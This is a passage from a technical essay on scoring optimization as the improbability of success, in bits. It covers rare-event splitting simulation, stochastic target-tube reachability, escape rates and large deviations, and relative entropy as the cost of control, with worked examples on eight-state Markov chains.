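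In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), the biologist Joe Felsenstein addressed the inference to a designer. He discussed a well-known simulation by Richard Dawkins, in which random changes and selection turn a string of letters into a line from Shakespeare. By Felsenstein's figures, one version needs about 728 tries, while random typing would need about 10⁴⁰, a difference of some 124 bits. Dembski and Marks trace such gains to the fitness surface, which relates each genotype to its reproductive success. If the surface is smooth, small genetic changes usually have small effects, and selection can increase fitness step by step. Felsenstein replied that natural selection then works, and that the smoothness may not require a designer. Most things interact only weakly, so moving a pebble in a garden doesn't rearrange the trees and fences. The same feature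 of physics could make fitness surfaces smooth.

In a later post, *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), Felsenstein explained that he and English accepted the theorems and disputed only the conclusions drawn from them. It seems right to treat the measure the same way, because a log ratio shows how much more often one process succeeds than another, but not where the advantage came from.

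### Estimating the score by simulation

Probabilistic model checkers, the programs that Kwiatkowska and Parker's tutorial describes, can calculate time-bounded reachability exactly for a Markov chain of moderate size. They can do this by working backwards from the deadline. With no steps left, the probability of success is 1 inside the target and 0 outside. With one more step left, each outside state gets the average of its successors' probabilities, weighted by how likely each successor is. Repeating this once per step gives the answer for every starting state.

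The calculation needs a number for every state, and large systems have too many states. It becomes harder when the time until the next event depends on how long a component has already been running. The usual alternative is statistical model checking, which simulates many histories and measures the share that reach the target in time. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) and a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026), address the main weakness of this method, which is estimating the probability of rare events.

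An event that scores *b* bits happens on average once in 2ᵇ runs, but if *b* is large, there is a 37% chance that it won't happen in that many runs. Measuring the score takes more runs than seeing the event once. The standard error after *N* runs is about √(2ᵇ/*N*) nats, by a formula that Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer derive for estimates of active information. Estimating a 20-bit score with a standard error of a quarter of a bit therefore takes about 35 million runs.

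Multilevel splitting reduces the cost by dividing the event into stages. Take a sequence of regions, each inside the one before, with the target as the last. A history can't be in the target without also being in all the larger regions, so the probability of reaching the target by the deadline is a product:

*P*(reach region 1) × *P*(reach region 2, given region 1) × … × *P*(reach the target, given the region before it),

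where every "reach" means "reach by the deadline". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the bits of the stages add up to the score.

In the eight-state memoryless system, the regions could be the top four states, the top two and the best one. With a deadline at step 10, the stages contribute 0.001, 0.082 and 0.357 bits, a total of 0.44. In a single draw, each stage would contribute exactly 1 bit. Having ten draws reduces the first stage's contribution to almost zero but reduces the last stage's by less.

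The simulation starts many runs and saves the state of each one that reaches the first region. It then starts new runs from copies of the saved states, and repeats this until some runs reach the target. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) illustrates the idea with a coin that must land heads three times. The simulation copies runs with more heads so far because they are more likely to succeed. To compensate for the copying, it counts each success as a fraction, which is 1/7 in the example. With suitable weights the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) discusses this property for splitting in general.

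Suppose a 20-bit event divides into ten 2-bit stages, and the chance of completing a stage doesn't depend on how the run entered it. With 1,000 runs per stage, the standard error is again about a quarter of a bit, but the estimate takes 10,000 partial runs instead of 35 million full ones.

Real systems rarely divide so neatly, so someone has to choose an importance function, which assigns each state a number for how promising it is, and the thresholds at which to copy runs. Dengler and colleagues note that with too few thresholds most runs die out before reaching the target, while too many slow the simulation down. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) mentions methods that estimate an importance function by analyzing the process backwards in time. Altair deliberately keeps a state's prospects out of the state ordering, so a state can rank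 high and still be a dead end. The ordering may therefore be a poor substitute for an importance function. In an unbiased method, a poor choice of importance function makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift its average.

The chance of reaching the target also depends on timing. In an example by Dengler and colleagues, a system has a backup power supply and a grid connection, and it fails only if the backup fails first and the grid second. The shortest route to failure requires the backup to fail twice, each time near its minimum of 9.8 time units, while the grid lasts for its maximum of 20. Two states with the same components working can therefore be at very different distances from failure, depending on how much time each component has left. The 2025 method works backwards from the target and accounts for these remaining times. The 2026 version also tracks the total time elapsed and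 abandons a run as soon as it can no longer reach the target before the deadline. This saves computing time for runs that can still reach the target, and it leaves the estimated probability unchanged on average because the abandoned runs would have missed the deadline anyway.

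## How is success scored when the target changes with time?

A deadline leaves the target region fixed, but in many tasks the region moves or shrinks. A spacecraft that docks with another must stay in the cone where its sensors work, and at the last step it must be at the port and almost at rest. Control engineers describe such a goal by a target tube, a sequence of regions *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ with one region for each step. A history succeeds if its state is in the prescribed region at every step. If *X*ₖ is the state at step *k* under the baseline, then

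score = −log₂ *P*(*X*₁ ∈ *T*₁, *X*₂ ∈ *T*₂, …, *X*ₙ ∈ *T*ₙ).

### Three familiar goals as tubes

If every region except the last is the whole state space, only the final state matters, as in the original measure. If all the regions are the same, the system must stay in that region throughout, which control theorists call viability. In a reach-avoid problem, the system must stay in a safe region and end in a target, so the last region is the target and all the others are the safe region.

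Suppose that in the eight-state system the best state is the target and the worst is dangerous. In the eight-state version of the persistent process, the system keeps its state with probability 0.92 at each step and otherwise draws one at random from all eight. It then enters any given state with probability 0.01 and leaves it with probability 0.07, as before.

| Goal over ten steps | Memoryless process | Persistent process |
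|---|---|---|
| In the best state at step 10 | 3.00 bits | 3.00 bits |
| Never in the worst state | 1.93 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Never in the worst state, and in the best at step 10 | 4.73 bits | 3.13 bits |

Under the persistent process, avoiding the worst state adds only 0.13 bits to the goal of ending in the best one, because a system that is in the best state at step 10 has probably been there for some time.

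The last goal requires the system to be in the target at exactly step 10. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) covers a version in which the system may arrive at any time up to the deadline, provided it has not entered the dangerous region first. Separate requirements for each step can't express this goal, because whether the system may be outside the target at step 5 depends on what happens at other steps. Making the target absorbing solves the problem, because a system that arrives early is then still there at step 10. The scores fall to 1.08 bits for the memoryless process and 2.42 bits for the persistent one.

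### From guarantees to probabilities

The earliest work on target tubes used no probabilities. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) assumed only that disturbances stay within known bounds, and looked for controls that keep a system in the tube even if an opponent chooses the disturbances. They worked backwards from the last region, finding all the states from which some control leads into it whatever the disturbance. They kept the states that also lay in the region one time step earlier, then repeated the procedure with those states as the new target until they reached the start. The result for each starting state is a yes or no answer to whether the system can be guaranteed to stay in the tube.

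Such guarantees are rarely available if a disturbance can be arbitrarily large, as normally distributed noise can. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) keeps the backward procedure but calculates probabilities instead. Its example is a heating system that can warm only one of two rooms at a time and sometimes fails to carry out a command. It is 6 °C outside, and both rooms must stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours. From suitable starting temperatures, the best switching rule has at least a 97% chance of success.

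Abate and colleagues also let the safe region vary with time. Steering a system towards an operating point and holding it there then means keeping it in a tube that narrows around the point. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010) studied the reach-avoid problem. In *Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018), Vinod and Oishi treated the reach-avoid and viability problems as special cases of one problem.

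### The backward recursion

Vinod and Oishi number the steps from 0 to *N*. Let *V*ₖ(x) be the best attainable probability of staying in the tube from step *k* to the end, if the system is in state x at step *k*. Then

- *V*_N(x) = 1 if x is in the last region, and 0 otherwise;
- *V*ₖ(x) = the maximum, over the available controls, of the expected value of *V*ₖ₊₁ at the next state, if x is in region *k*, and 0 otherwise.

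The control chosen at each step maximizes the probability of staying inside for all remaining steps, not just the next one. At step 0, the recursion gives the highest attainable probability for every starting state.

In their one-dimensional example, the state is a number. At each of five steps, it changes by an amount a controller chooses, from −0.1 to 0.1, plus random noise with variance 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 0.03). The region at step *k* extends from −0.6ᵏ to 0.6ᵏ, so the state must be within 1 of zero at the start, then within 0.6, 0.36, 0.216, 0.130 and finally 0.078.

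At step 4, a controller can cancel any deviation of up to 0.1, leaving only the noise, which stays within 0.078 with probability 98.6%. At the edge of the region, the control falls 0.03 short, and the probability of success is 93.6%. Calculated back to step 0, the probability of success is about 98.6% for a start at zero, 96% at 0.4 and 80% at 0.46. Starts beyond 0.516 would fail even without noise, because three moves of 0.1 don't bring the state within 0.216 by step 3.

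Vinod and Oishi calculated this example on a grid of 201 points, but the same spacing in 40 dimensions would need 201⁴⁰ points. For linear systems with convex regions and suitable noise, they prove that the starting states with at least a given chance of success form a convex set, so a few points on its boundary are enough to approximate it from inside. They find these points by fixing the whole sequence of controls in advance. The resulting probabilities are therefore lower bounds on what a controller that reacts to the noise could achieve.

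This method solved a 40-dimensional reach-avoid problem over five steps in 12 to 15 minutes on a laptop. In two dimensions the grid method was faster, taking 6 seconds instead of 10. For one version of the spacecraft docking problem, the new method took 9 seconds, while an earlier grid-based method took 2.3 hours. The calculated probabilities were on average only about 0.01 below those found by simulation.

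They also had a vehicle follow a box that moves along a curved path and shrinks over 50 steps. This took 30 seconds, but the estimated probabilities of staying inside the box were too low by 0.13 on average, because the method adds up the chances of being outside at each step, which overstates the chance of ever leaving the box.

### The best attainable probability and the baseline probability

The recursion gives the best controller's probability of success, but an improbability score requires the probability of success under the baseline. Abate and colleagues prove that the same recursion, without the maximization, gives this probability for any fixed control rule. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, get the same result by limiting the controls available in each state to the one the rule prescribes.

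Suppose the baseline in the one-dimensional example applies no control. From a start at zero, the state stays in the tube with probability 0.73, so success scores 0.46 bits. From a start at 0.4, the state stays in the tube only if noise alone carries it most of the way to zero. The probability of this is less than 3 in a million, so success scores more than 18 bits. The best attainable probabilities for these two starts, 98.6% and 96%, do not reflect this difference.

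A smaller example can be worked by hand. Draw one of eight equally likely states afresh at each of three steps, and let the regions be the best four states at step 1, the best two at step 2 and the best one at step 3. Working backwards,

- from any state at step 2, the probability of being in the last region at step 3 is 1/8;
- from any state at step 1, the probability of being in both later regions is 2/8 × 1/8 = 1/32;
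- before the first draw, the probability of following the whole tube is 4/8 × 1/32 = 1/64.

Following the tube scores 6 bits, of which being in the best state at step 3 accounts for 3 and the requirements at steps 1 and 2 account for the rest. Under the persistent process, following the tube scores 3.15 bits, because a system in the best state at step 3 has usually been there since step 1, and the best state lies in all three regions.

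Now suppose a controller can see the state and either hold it or draw a new one. In the best state it should hold. In the second-best state at step 1, holding keeps the system in the tube at step 2, but success then depends on drawing the best state at step 3, which has probability 1/8. Drawing at once succeeds with probability 1/8 + 1/8 × 1/8 = 9/64, which is slightly better, even though the system leaves the tube immediately with probability 3/4. With the best choices throughout, the controller follows the tube with probability 91/512, or 0.178.

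Success still scores 6 bits because the baseline hasn't changed. The controller's active information is log₂(0.178 ÷ 1/64) = 3.51 bits. The remaining 2.49 bits, −log₂ 0.178, are due to luck, even for the best controller with these means.

Many approximate methods, including Vinod and Oishi's and the one in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026), give lower bounds on the probability of success. A lower bound is cautious for showing that a controller is safe, but a baseline probability that is too low makes the score too high. A claim that a result scores at least 20 bits therefore needs an upper bound on the baseline probability. In *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube*, Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2018) compute both inner and outer approximations of the set of starting states with at least a given chance of success. Any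 state beyond the outer approximation has a lower chance than that, which gives the upper bound needed for the score.

### One step outside the tube

A history that leaves the tube for a single step fails, just like one that is never inside it. In the hand example, 11 in 64 baseline histories miss exactly one region and 21 in 64 miss all three, and both groups count equally as failures.

Schmid and colleagues express this by adding a yes/no record to the state. It starts at 1 if the system starts inside, drops to 0 at the first exit and never returns to 1. After an exit, the rest of the history is irrelevant, as *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) also points out for reach-avoid problems. Bringing the system back therefore doesn't increase the probability of success, so a controller that maximizes this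 probability need not do it. Schmid and colleagues studied controllers that minimize cost while keeping the probability of an exit below a limit, and warn that the best ones may be "controversial". Where every safe control has a high cost, such a controller may choose a control that is likely to cause an exit.

This is reasonable if leaving the tube means a collision, but not if it means a room is slightly too cold for ten minutes. Bertsekas (1972) noted in *Infinite Time Reachability* that his formulation penalizes small and large deviations equally, which may be undesirable. A system can also leave the tube without failing. In *Real-Time Spatiotemporal Tubes for Dynamic Unsafe Sets* (2025), the tube is a ball whose center and radius change to lead a system past moving obstacles and into a target on time. Histories outside the ball may still avoid the obstacles and arrive on time, so the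 score for following the tube can exceed the score for the actual goal.

Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, object that the probability of a harmful outcome may not indicate its severity. They measure how far a history strays from the desired region at its worst moment, then average this distance over the worst x% of cases, for a chosen x. This requires a measure of distance, which an ordering of states does not provide.

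One can also grade failures while keeping the improbability score, by using a series of ever wider tubes and scoring each history by the narrowest one that contains it. The success event then consists of all histories that stray no further from the target than the observed one.

In the hand example, a system that is in the second-best state at all three steps misses only the last region, by one place. If each wider tube adds one state to every region, the narrowest tube that contains this history has regions of five, three and two states. Its baseline probability is 30/512, so the history scores 4.09 bits instead of failing. The score also depends on how the tubes widen, which someone has to choose. If the regions double in size instead, to eight, four and two states, the same history scores 3 bits. With either choice, the score depends on how far the history strays outside the target regions,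 not on how long it stays outside, so giving credit for time spent inside requires a different success event.

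## How much credit should staying in a region earn?

A rule that gives credit for time spent inside a region has to specify how many steps inside count as success. The strictest rule requires every step, which amounts to judging a history by its minimum. The most lenient requires only one, which amounts to judging it by its maximum. Rules in between include requiring at least eight steps out of ten. Each rule defines a success event, so each has an improbability score.

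Under the memoryless process, the probability of being in the target at all ten steps is (1/8)¹⁰ = 2⁻³⁰, so the score is 30 bits. Under the persistent process, the system must start inside, with probability 1/8, and then stay there for the other nine steps. The probability of doing both is 1/8 × 0.93⁹ = 0.065, so the score is 3.94 bits.

For "at least eight of ten", the memoryless calculation only requires counting. There are 45 ways to place two steps outside, 10 ways to place one, and 1 way to place none, so the probability is

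(45 × 7² + 10 × 7 + 1) / 8¹⁰ = 2,276 / 2³⁰,

or about 2 in a million. The score is 18.85 bits.

Under the persistent process, a history's probability also depends on when it is outside the region. A history that is outside at steps 1 and 2 and inside from then on has probability 7/8 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.93⁷ = 0.0052. A history that is outside at steps 4 and 7 must leave twice and return twice, which has probability 1/8 × (0.07 × 0.01)² × 0.93⁵, or about 4 in 100 million. All 56 patterns together have probability 0.0865, which is 3.53 bits.

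| Steps inside, out of ten | Memoryless process | Persistent process |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.44 bits | 2.32 bits |
| At least 5 | 7.81 bits | 2.98 bits |
| At least 8 | 18.85 bits | 3.53 bits |
| All 10 | 30.00 bits | 3.94 bits |

In the persistent process, most of the score comes from being in the region at all. Staying for ten steps instead of one adds only 1.6 bits, compared with 29.6 in the memoryless process.

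### Why the scores of single steps do not simply add up

Scoring each step separately and adding up the results gives the right total for the memoryless process but overstates it for the persistent one. Each step inside the region scores 3 bits under either process, so ten steps add up to 30 bits under both, which is 26 bits too high for the persistent process.

The chain rule of probability shows where the error comes from. Let *A*ₜ be the event of being inside at step *t*. Then

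*P*(*A*₁ and … and *A*ₙ) = *P*(*A*₁) × *P*(*A*₂ | *A*₁) × … × *P*(*A*ₙ | *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Taking minus the base-2 logarithm turns the product into a sum:

score = −log₂ *P*(*A*₁) − log₂ *P*(*A*₂ | *A*₁) − … − log₂ *P*(*A*ₙ | *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ₋₁).

Scores add up over time as long as each step's probability is conditional on success so far. In the memoryless process, earlier success doesn't change the probability, so every term is 3 bits. In the persistent process, the first term is 3 bits and each of the other nine is −log₂ 0.93 = 0.105 bits, for a total of 3.94 bits.

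The shortcut replaces each conditional probability with the unconditional 1/8, so it overcounts whenever a process in the region tends to stay there by itself. It can also undercount. Suppose a process enters the region with probability 1/7 from outside and always leaves at the next step. It is inside 1/8 of the time, so the shortcut gives 6 bits for two successive steps inside, even though the process can never stay inside for two steps in a row.

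The same issue affects the total proposed in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*. It adds up the expected bits at each step, so it doesn't measure how improbable the whole history was. It may still be a sensible measure of value, since a warm room is worth something every day it is warm.

*Defining optimization*, a page on this problem in agent foundations, mentions a capped bottle of water. The water stays inside, but most people would not call the cap an optimizer. If the baseline includes the cap, the probability that the water stays for another step, given that it has stayed so far, is close to 1, so an hour in the bottle adds almost nothing to the score. The shortcut would instead add an equal amount for every second.

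### The escape rate

The 0.105 bits per further step is the persistent process's escape rate, the long-run rate at which the baseline probability of still being in the region shrinks. The memoryless process has an escape rate of 3 bits per step. Under the persistent process, a system would have to stay in the region for 259 steps to score the 30 bits that ten steps earn under the memoryless process.

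These two rates are easy to find because leaving is equally likely from anywhere in the region. Usually some states are closer to the exit than others. Let **M** be the matrix of transition probabilities among the states inside the region. Brevitt and Klages (2026), in *Quasi-stationary and quasi-ergodic distributions in the Pelikan random map*, give the standard result for finitely many states. If the system can get from any inside state to any other without leaving, and does not move among them in a fixed cycle, then the probability of still being inside eventually shrinks by a constant factor λ at each step, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of **M**. In bits,

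escape rate = −log₂ λ.

Suppose a region consists of a core and an edge. From the core, the system stays put with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to the edge. From the edge, it returns to the core with probability 0.1, stays put with probability 0.7 and leaves the region with probability 0.2. The largest eigenvalue is 0.941, so the escape rate is 0.087 bits per step.

The score for the first few steps depends on where the system starts. If it starts in the core, the next three steps inside add 0, 0.03 and 0.05 bits. If it starts at the edge, they add 0.32, 0.28 and 0.24. Both sequences approach 0.087, because the longer a history stays inside, the less its position depends on where it started. In the long run, 71% of the histories still inside are in the core at any given step and 29% are at the edge. A fifth of those at the edge leave, so 5.9% of the remaining histories leave at each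 step.

This 71–29 split is a quasi-stationary distribution, meaning that it stays the same from step to step among histories that have not yet left the region. Méléard and Villemonais (2011) survey these distributions for populations that eventually die out in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*. If a population starts in a quasi-stationary distribution, its probability of dying out is the same at every step it survives to. From many other starts, this probability settles at a constant over time. They relate this settling to the "mortality plateau" that demographers have observed at advanced ages.

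Estimating the escape rate from where surviving histories spent their time would be a mistake because, as Brevitt and Klages point out, this time average generally differs from the quasi-stationary distribution. In the example, histories that survive for a long time spend only about 15% of it at the edge, because most of those that stayed there longer left the region. Multiplying that share by the exit probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 2.9% per step, half the true figure.

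A process may also leave a region before it settles there. Méléard and Villemonais simulate a population that moves among 100 sizes and can die out suddenly at any size. With a low extinction rate, it comes close to the quasi-stationary distribution while survival is still almost certain. With a rate 500 times higher, it comes equally close only after the probability of survival falls below about 3 in 10 million. In a region that empties this quickly, and where some states are closer to the exit than others, the score for a realistic stay depends mainly on the starting state and is hard to predict from the escape rate.

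A system with infinitely many states may have more than one escape rate. Brevitt and Klages study a random walk with a continuous range of quasi-stationary distributions, each with its own escape rate. In such a case, how the baseline started can permanently affect how fast the score grows.

### Credit for a share of the time

Counting patterns becomes laborious over long periods, but large-deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of unusual averages shrink, provides an approximation. For independent steps with success probability *p*, Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, derive the rate for a fraction *s* of successes. In bits per step it is

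*I*(*s*) = *s* log₂(*s*/*p*) + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*)).

When 80% of the time is spent inside the region and *p* = 1/8, this is 0.8 × log₂ 6.4 + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.875), or about 1.72 bits per step. That gives 17.2 bits over ten steps, while the exact value is 18.85 bits.

The estimate is too low because the formula gives a lower bound on the score. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (2018) shows that the probability of at least this many successes is never more than 2^(−*n I*(*s*)). The bounds in *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* (2022) put the score for exactly eight successes between 1.66 and 1.84 bits above the formula. The true difference is 1.73 bits, or 1.68 if nine or ten successes also count. The gap grows slowly, reaching about 3.3 bits over 100 steps, when the formula gives 172, so it hardly matters for long periods.

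For a Markov chain, Burenev and colleagues weight the transition matrix by multiplying the probability of every move that ends inside the region by e^*k*. They then take λ(*k*), the natural logarithm of the new matrix's largest eigenvalue. The rate, in nats, is the highest value of *ks* − λ(*k*) over all *k*, where *s* is the fraction of time spent inside. For 80% of the time inside, the persistent process has a rate of only 0.055 bits per step. Burenev and colleagues explain the effect of persistence with a symmetric two-state chain, in which long runs in each state make lopsided averages more likely.

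For the persistent process, the approximation gives 0.55 bits over ten steps, far below the exact score of 3.53. The process stays inside for about 14 steps on average and outside for 100, so ten steps are too few for a long-run average to mean much. The formula also leaves out the 3 bits for starting inside. The approximation is more useful over 1,000 steps, where being inside 80% of the time scores roughly 55 bits, compared with about 1,720 under the memoryless process.

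Over short periods, persistent histories tend to stay entirely inside the region or entirely outside it. Under the persistent process, the probability of being inside for all ten of ten steps is 6.5%, while the probability for exactly nine is 1.0%. Pemmasani (2026), in *Occupation counts of rarely switching Markov chains*, proves a general result of this kind. In a long run, the most likely visit counts are those of a chain that stays in one state throughout, until the expected number of switches grows to the order of the logarithm of the number of steps. A target of "eight steps out of ten" is therefore only slightly easier to meet than "all ten" when the baseline is persistent.

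### Discounting as a random deadline

All these rules need a window of fixed length. A common way to avoid choosing one is to apply a discount factor γ, so that each step counts γ times as much as the step before. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the discounted occupancy of a state. For a region *A*, counting from step 1, it is

(1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ *P*(*X*ₜ ∈ *A*).

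The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over steps. This is a geometric distribution, in which step *t* has probability (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹. If a step is drawn from it at random, independently of the process, the sum above is the probability that the system is inside the region at that step. *Non-Convex Global Optimization as an Optimal Stabilization Problem* (Huang, Kalise and Kouhkouh, 2025) explains that in continuous time the random moment follows an exponential distribution. Without discounting, the moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window.

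We can also read the random step as a deadline. Suppose the history ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. It then reaches step *t* with probability γᵗ⁻¹, so the expected number of steps it spends in the region before ending is the discounted sum without the factor 1 − γ. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) states this identity for rewards in general. The history lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or ten steps for γ = 0.9.

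Other discount functions correspond to other random deadlines. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) treats the discount function as the probability that the process has not yet ended. If the rate of ending is constant but unknown, and follows a gamma distribution, the result is hyperbolic discounting, which falls more slowly at later times. The deadline can also depend on the system's own behavior. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) studies how to reach a target before the system leaves a safe region. A constant γ describes such cases poorly, since the probability of ending depends on the state.

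Under both processes in the running example, the discounted occupancy of the target is 1/8 for every γ, because the baseline is inside with probability 1/8 at every step. Being inside at the random moment therefore scores 3 bits under both. An average over steps ignores how the steps are related, and discounting does not change that. The processes come apart only when the success event involves several steps:

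| Goal | Memoryless, end at step 10 | Memoryless, random end | Persistent, end at step 10 | Persistent, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside at least once | 0.44 bits | 0.77 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.34 bits |
| Inside at the last step | 3.00 bits | 3.00 bits | 3.00 bits | 3.00 bits |
| Inside at every step | 30.00 bits | 6.15 bits | 3.94 bits | 3.70 bits |

A random deadline averaging ten steps lowers the memoryless score for unbroken presence from 30 bits to 6.15. One history in ten ends after the first step, so being inside once is enough, and these histories supply 89% of the probability of success. A random deadline is therefore a poor substitute for a fixed one when the aim is to reward a long stay.

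### What each rule rewards

The early, late and returning histories from the original eight-state example tied at 3 bits, but they now get different scores. The early history is in the target from step 2 to step 10, the returning history at steps 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the late history only at step 10. For each rule, the success event contains every ten-step history that does at least as well by that rule as the one being scored. The discounted rule uses γ = 0.5.

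| Rule | Baseline | Early | Returning | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival | Memoryless | 2.09 | 2.09 | 0.44 |
| | Persistent | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.32 |
| Longest unbroken stay | Memoryless | 26.09 | 6.17 | 0.44 |
| | Persistent | 3.74 | 2.64 | 2.32 |
| Total steps inside | Memoryless | 23.85 | 5.19 | 0.44 |
| | Persistent | 3.73 | 2.80 | 2.32 |
| Discounted steps inside | Memoryless | 3.00 | 2.99 | 0.44 |
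| | Persistent | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.32 |

First arrival rewards only speed, so the early and returning histories still tie. It suits a parcel, which has to arrive only once. Longest stay and total time both put the early history well ahead, but they can disagree about other pairs. Suppose one system is inside for four steps in a row and then never again, while another is outside only at steps 4 and 8. The first scores higher on longest stay, but the second scores higher on total time, by eight steps to four. Total time suits a solar panel, which collects energy whenever the sun is on it. Unbroken presence matters for a cell culture that dies the first time it gets cold.

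The discounted rule mostly rewards early arrival. At γ = 0.5, each step counts for more than all later steps in the window combined, so a history that is inside only at step 1 ranks above the early history, which is inside for nine steps. The early history therefore scores at most about 3 bits. As γ approaches 1, the ranking approaches the ranking by total time.

A path can spend a very high share of its time in a region without staying there continuously, since 99.9% of a million steps still leaves a thousand steps outside. Huang and colleagues prove the two properties separately for paths that search for the lowest points of a function. They first show that the share of time spent far from those points becomes negligible as the discount rate falls or the period grows. They then show that a path that comes close enough stays close for the rest of the period.

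## What does it take to keep a system in a region?

A score of 30 bits for a ten-step stay measures how rarely the baseline would produce one, but not how much effort a controller (anything that acts on the system to steer it) would need to produce it. That effort can be defined exactly in at least two ways, as how much the controller changes the system's behavior or as how much information it needs about the system's state. The improbability score is directly related to the first.

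### The smallest change that makes success certain

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let *P* be the baseline over histories, and let *Q* be the distribution that results when somebody intervenes. The relative entropy of *Q* with respect to *P* is

*D*(*Q*‖*P*) = Σₕ *Q*(*h*) log₂ (*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*)),

where the sum runs over all histories *h* that *Q* makes possible. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if *Q* allows a history that cannot occur under *P*. Making a fair coin land heads every time is a change of 1 bit, while making it land heads 90% of the time is a change of 0.53 bits.

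Now suppose the intervention makes a success event *E* certain, so that only histories in *E* can occur under *Q*. For such a history, *P*(*h*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*h* | *E*). Substituting this into the definition gives

*D*(*Q*‖*P*) = −log₂ *P*(*E*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *P*(· | *E*)).

The first term is the improbability score, which is the same for every *Q*. The second is another relative entropy, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if *Q* equals *P*(· | *E*). The smallest change that guarantees success therefore equals the improbability score. The only way to achieve it is to keep the successful baseline histories in their original proportions and drop the rest.

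The second term is the excess, the change that success did not require. The AI that vaporizes a coin to keep it from landing heads scores one bit because one bit of change would have been enough. Its actual change is far larger, since it also builds a structure around a star, which the baseline almost never produces.

Arrival by a deadline shows how much the method matters. In the memoryless process, three controllers could each guarantee that the system reaches the target by step 10:

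| Controller | Change in bits |
|---|---|
| Forces entry at step 1 | 3.00 |
| Waits, then forces entry at step 10 if the system has not yet arrived | 0.90 |
| Follows the baseline conditioned on arrival | 0.44 |

The last controller hardly interferes at first. It raises the probability of entry from 0.125 to 0.170 at step 1, to 0.533 at step 9 if the system is still outside, and to 1 at step 10. For a ten-step stay in the persistent process, the controller that uses the fewest bits starts the system inside, which takes 3 bits, and then blocks the exit nine times, which takes 0.105 bits each time.

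If success need only have probability *q*, and its baseline probability is *p*, the smallest change required is *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) bits. The same formula gives the large-deviation rate for independent steps. Keeping the system in the region for ten steps with probability 0.9 takes at least 3.09 bits of change, compared with 3.94 for certainty.

Chetrite and Touchette (2015), in *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes*, prove a long-run version for averages over time. A process conditioned on an unusual average behaves in the long run like the process closest to the original in relative entropy, among those with fixed transition rules that make that average typical. The relative entropy of this closest process to the original, per unit of time, is the large-deviation rate. Under the persistent process, spending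 80% of the time inside the region had a rate of 0.055 bits per step. The closest process that typically spends 80% of its time there enters the region with probability 0.053 instead of 0.01 and leaves with probability 0.013 instead of 0.07.

### When control has a price

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) uses relative entropy as the cost of control. The controller chooses the transition probabilities directly. Its total cost is the relative entropy between those probabilities and the passive dynamics, which is what the system does without control, plus a cost for each state it visits. In one example, a fair coin has a state cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best controller biases the coin to land heads 27% of the time, because ruling out heads altogether would add more control cost than it would save in state cost.

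Let *v*(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x, with relative entropy measured in nats. Todorov shows that e^(−*v*(x)) is the average of e^(−total state cost) over the passive histories that start at x. If successful histories have a total state cost of zero and failures an infinite one, the exponential is 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average is then the probability of success, and *v*(x) is the improbability score in nats. The optimal controller conditions on success one step at a time, multiplying each passive transition probability by the probability of success from the next state and then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

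In continuous time, the cost equals the square of the control signal divided by twice the variance of the noise, a form familiar to engineers. Halving the noise's standard deviation quadruples the cost of the same push. The cost therefore measures how much a push stands out from the noise, not how much fuel it burns. As Todorov notes, this equivalence requires noise and control to act on the system in the same directions.

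The main limit of this result is that the minimum assumes the controller can alter every transition, including those due to chance events beyond its reach. *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost* (Bušić and Meyn, 2018) gives the example of a car that has to climb a hill in wind and rain. Applying the optimal formula to the whole system would mean that the driver's actions "modify the weather".

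To see the difference, suppose two fair coins are flipped and success means at least one head, which has probability 3/4 and scores 0.42 bits. The smallest change that guarantees success makes each coin land heads two-thirds of the time. If the controller can set only one coin and must do so before seeing the other, it has to make its coin land heads every time, which is a change of 1 bit. If it sees the other coin first, it needs to intervene only after tails, so the average change is 0.5 bits.

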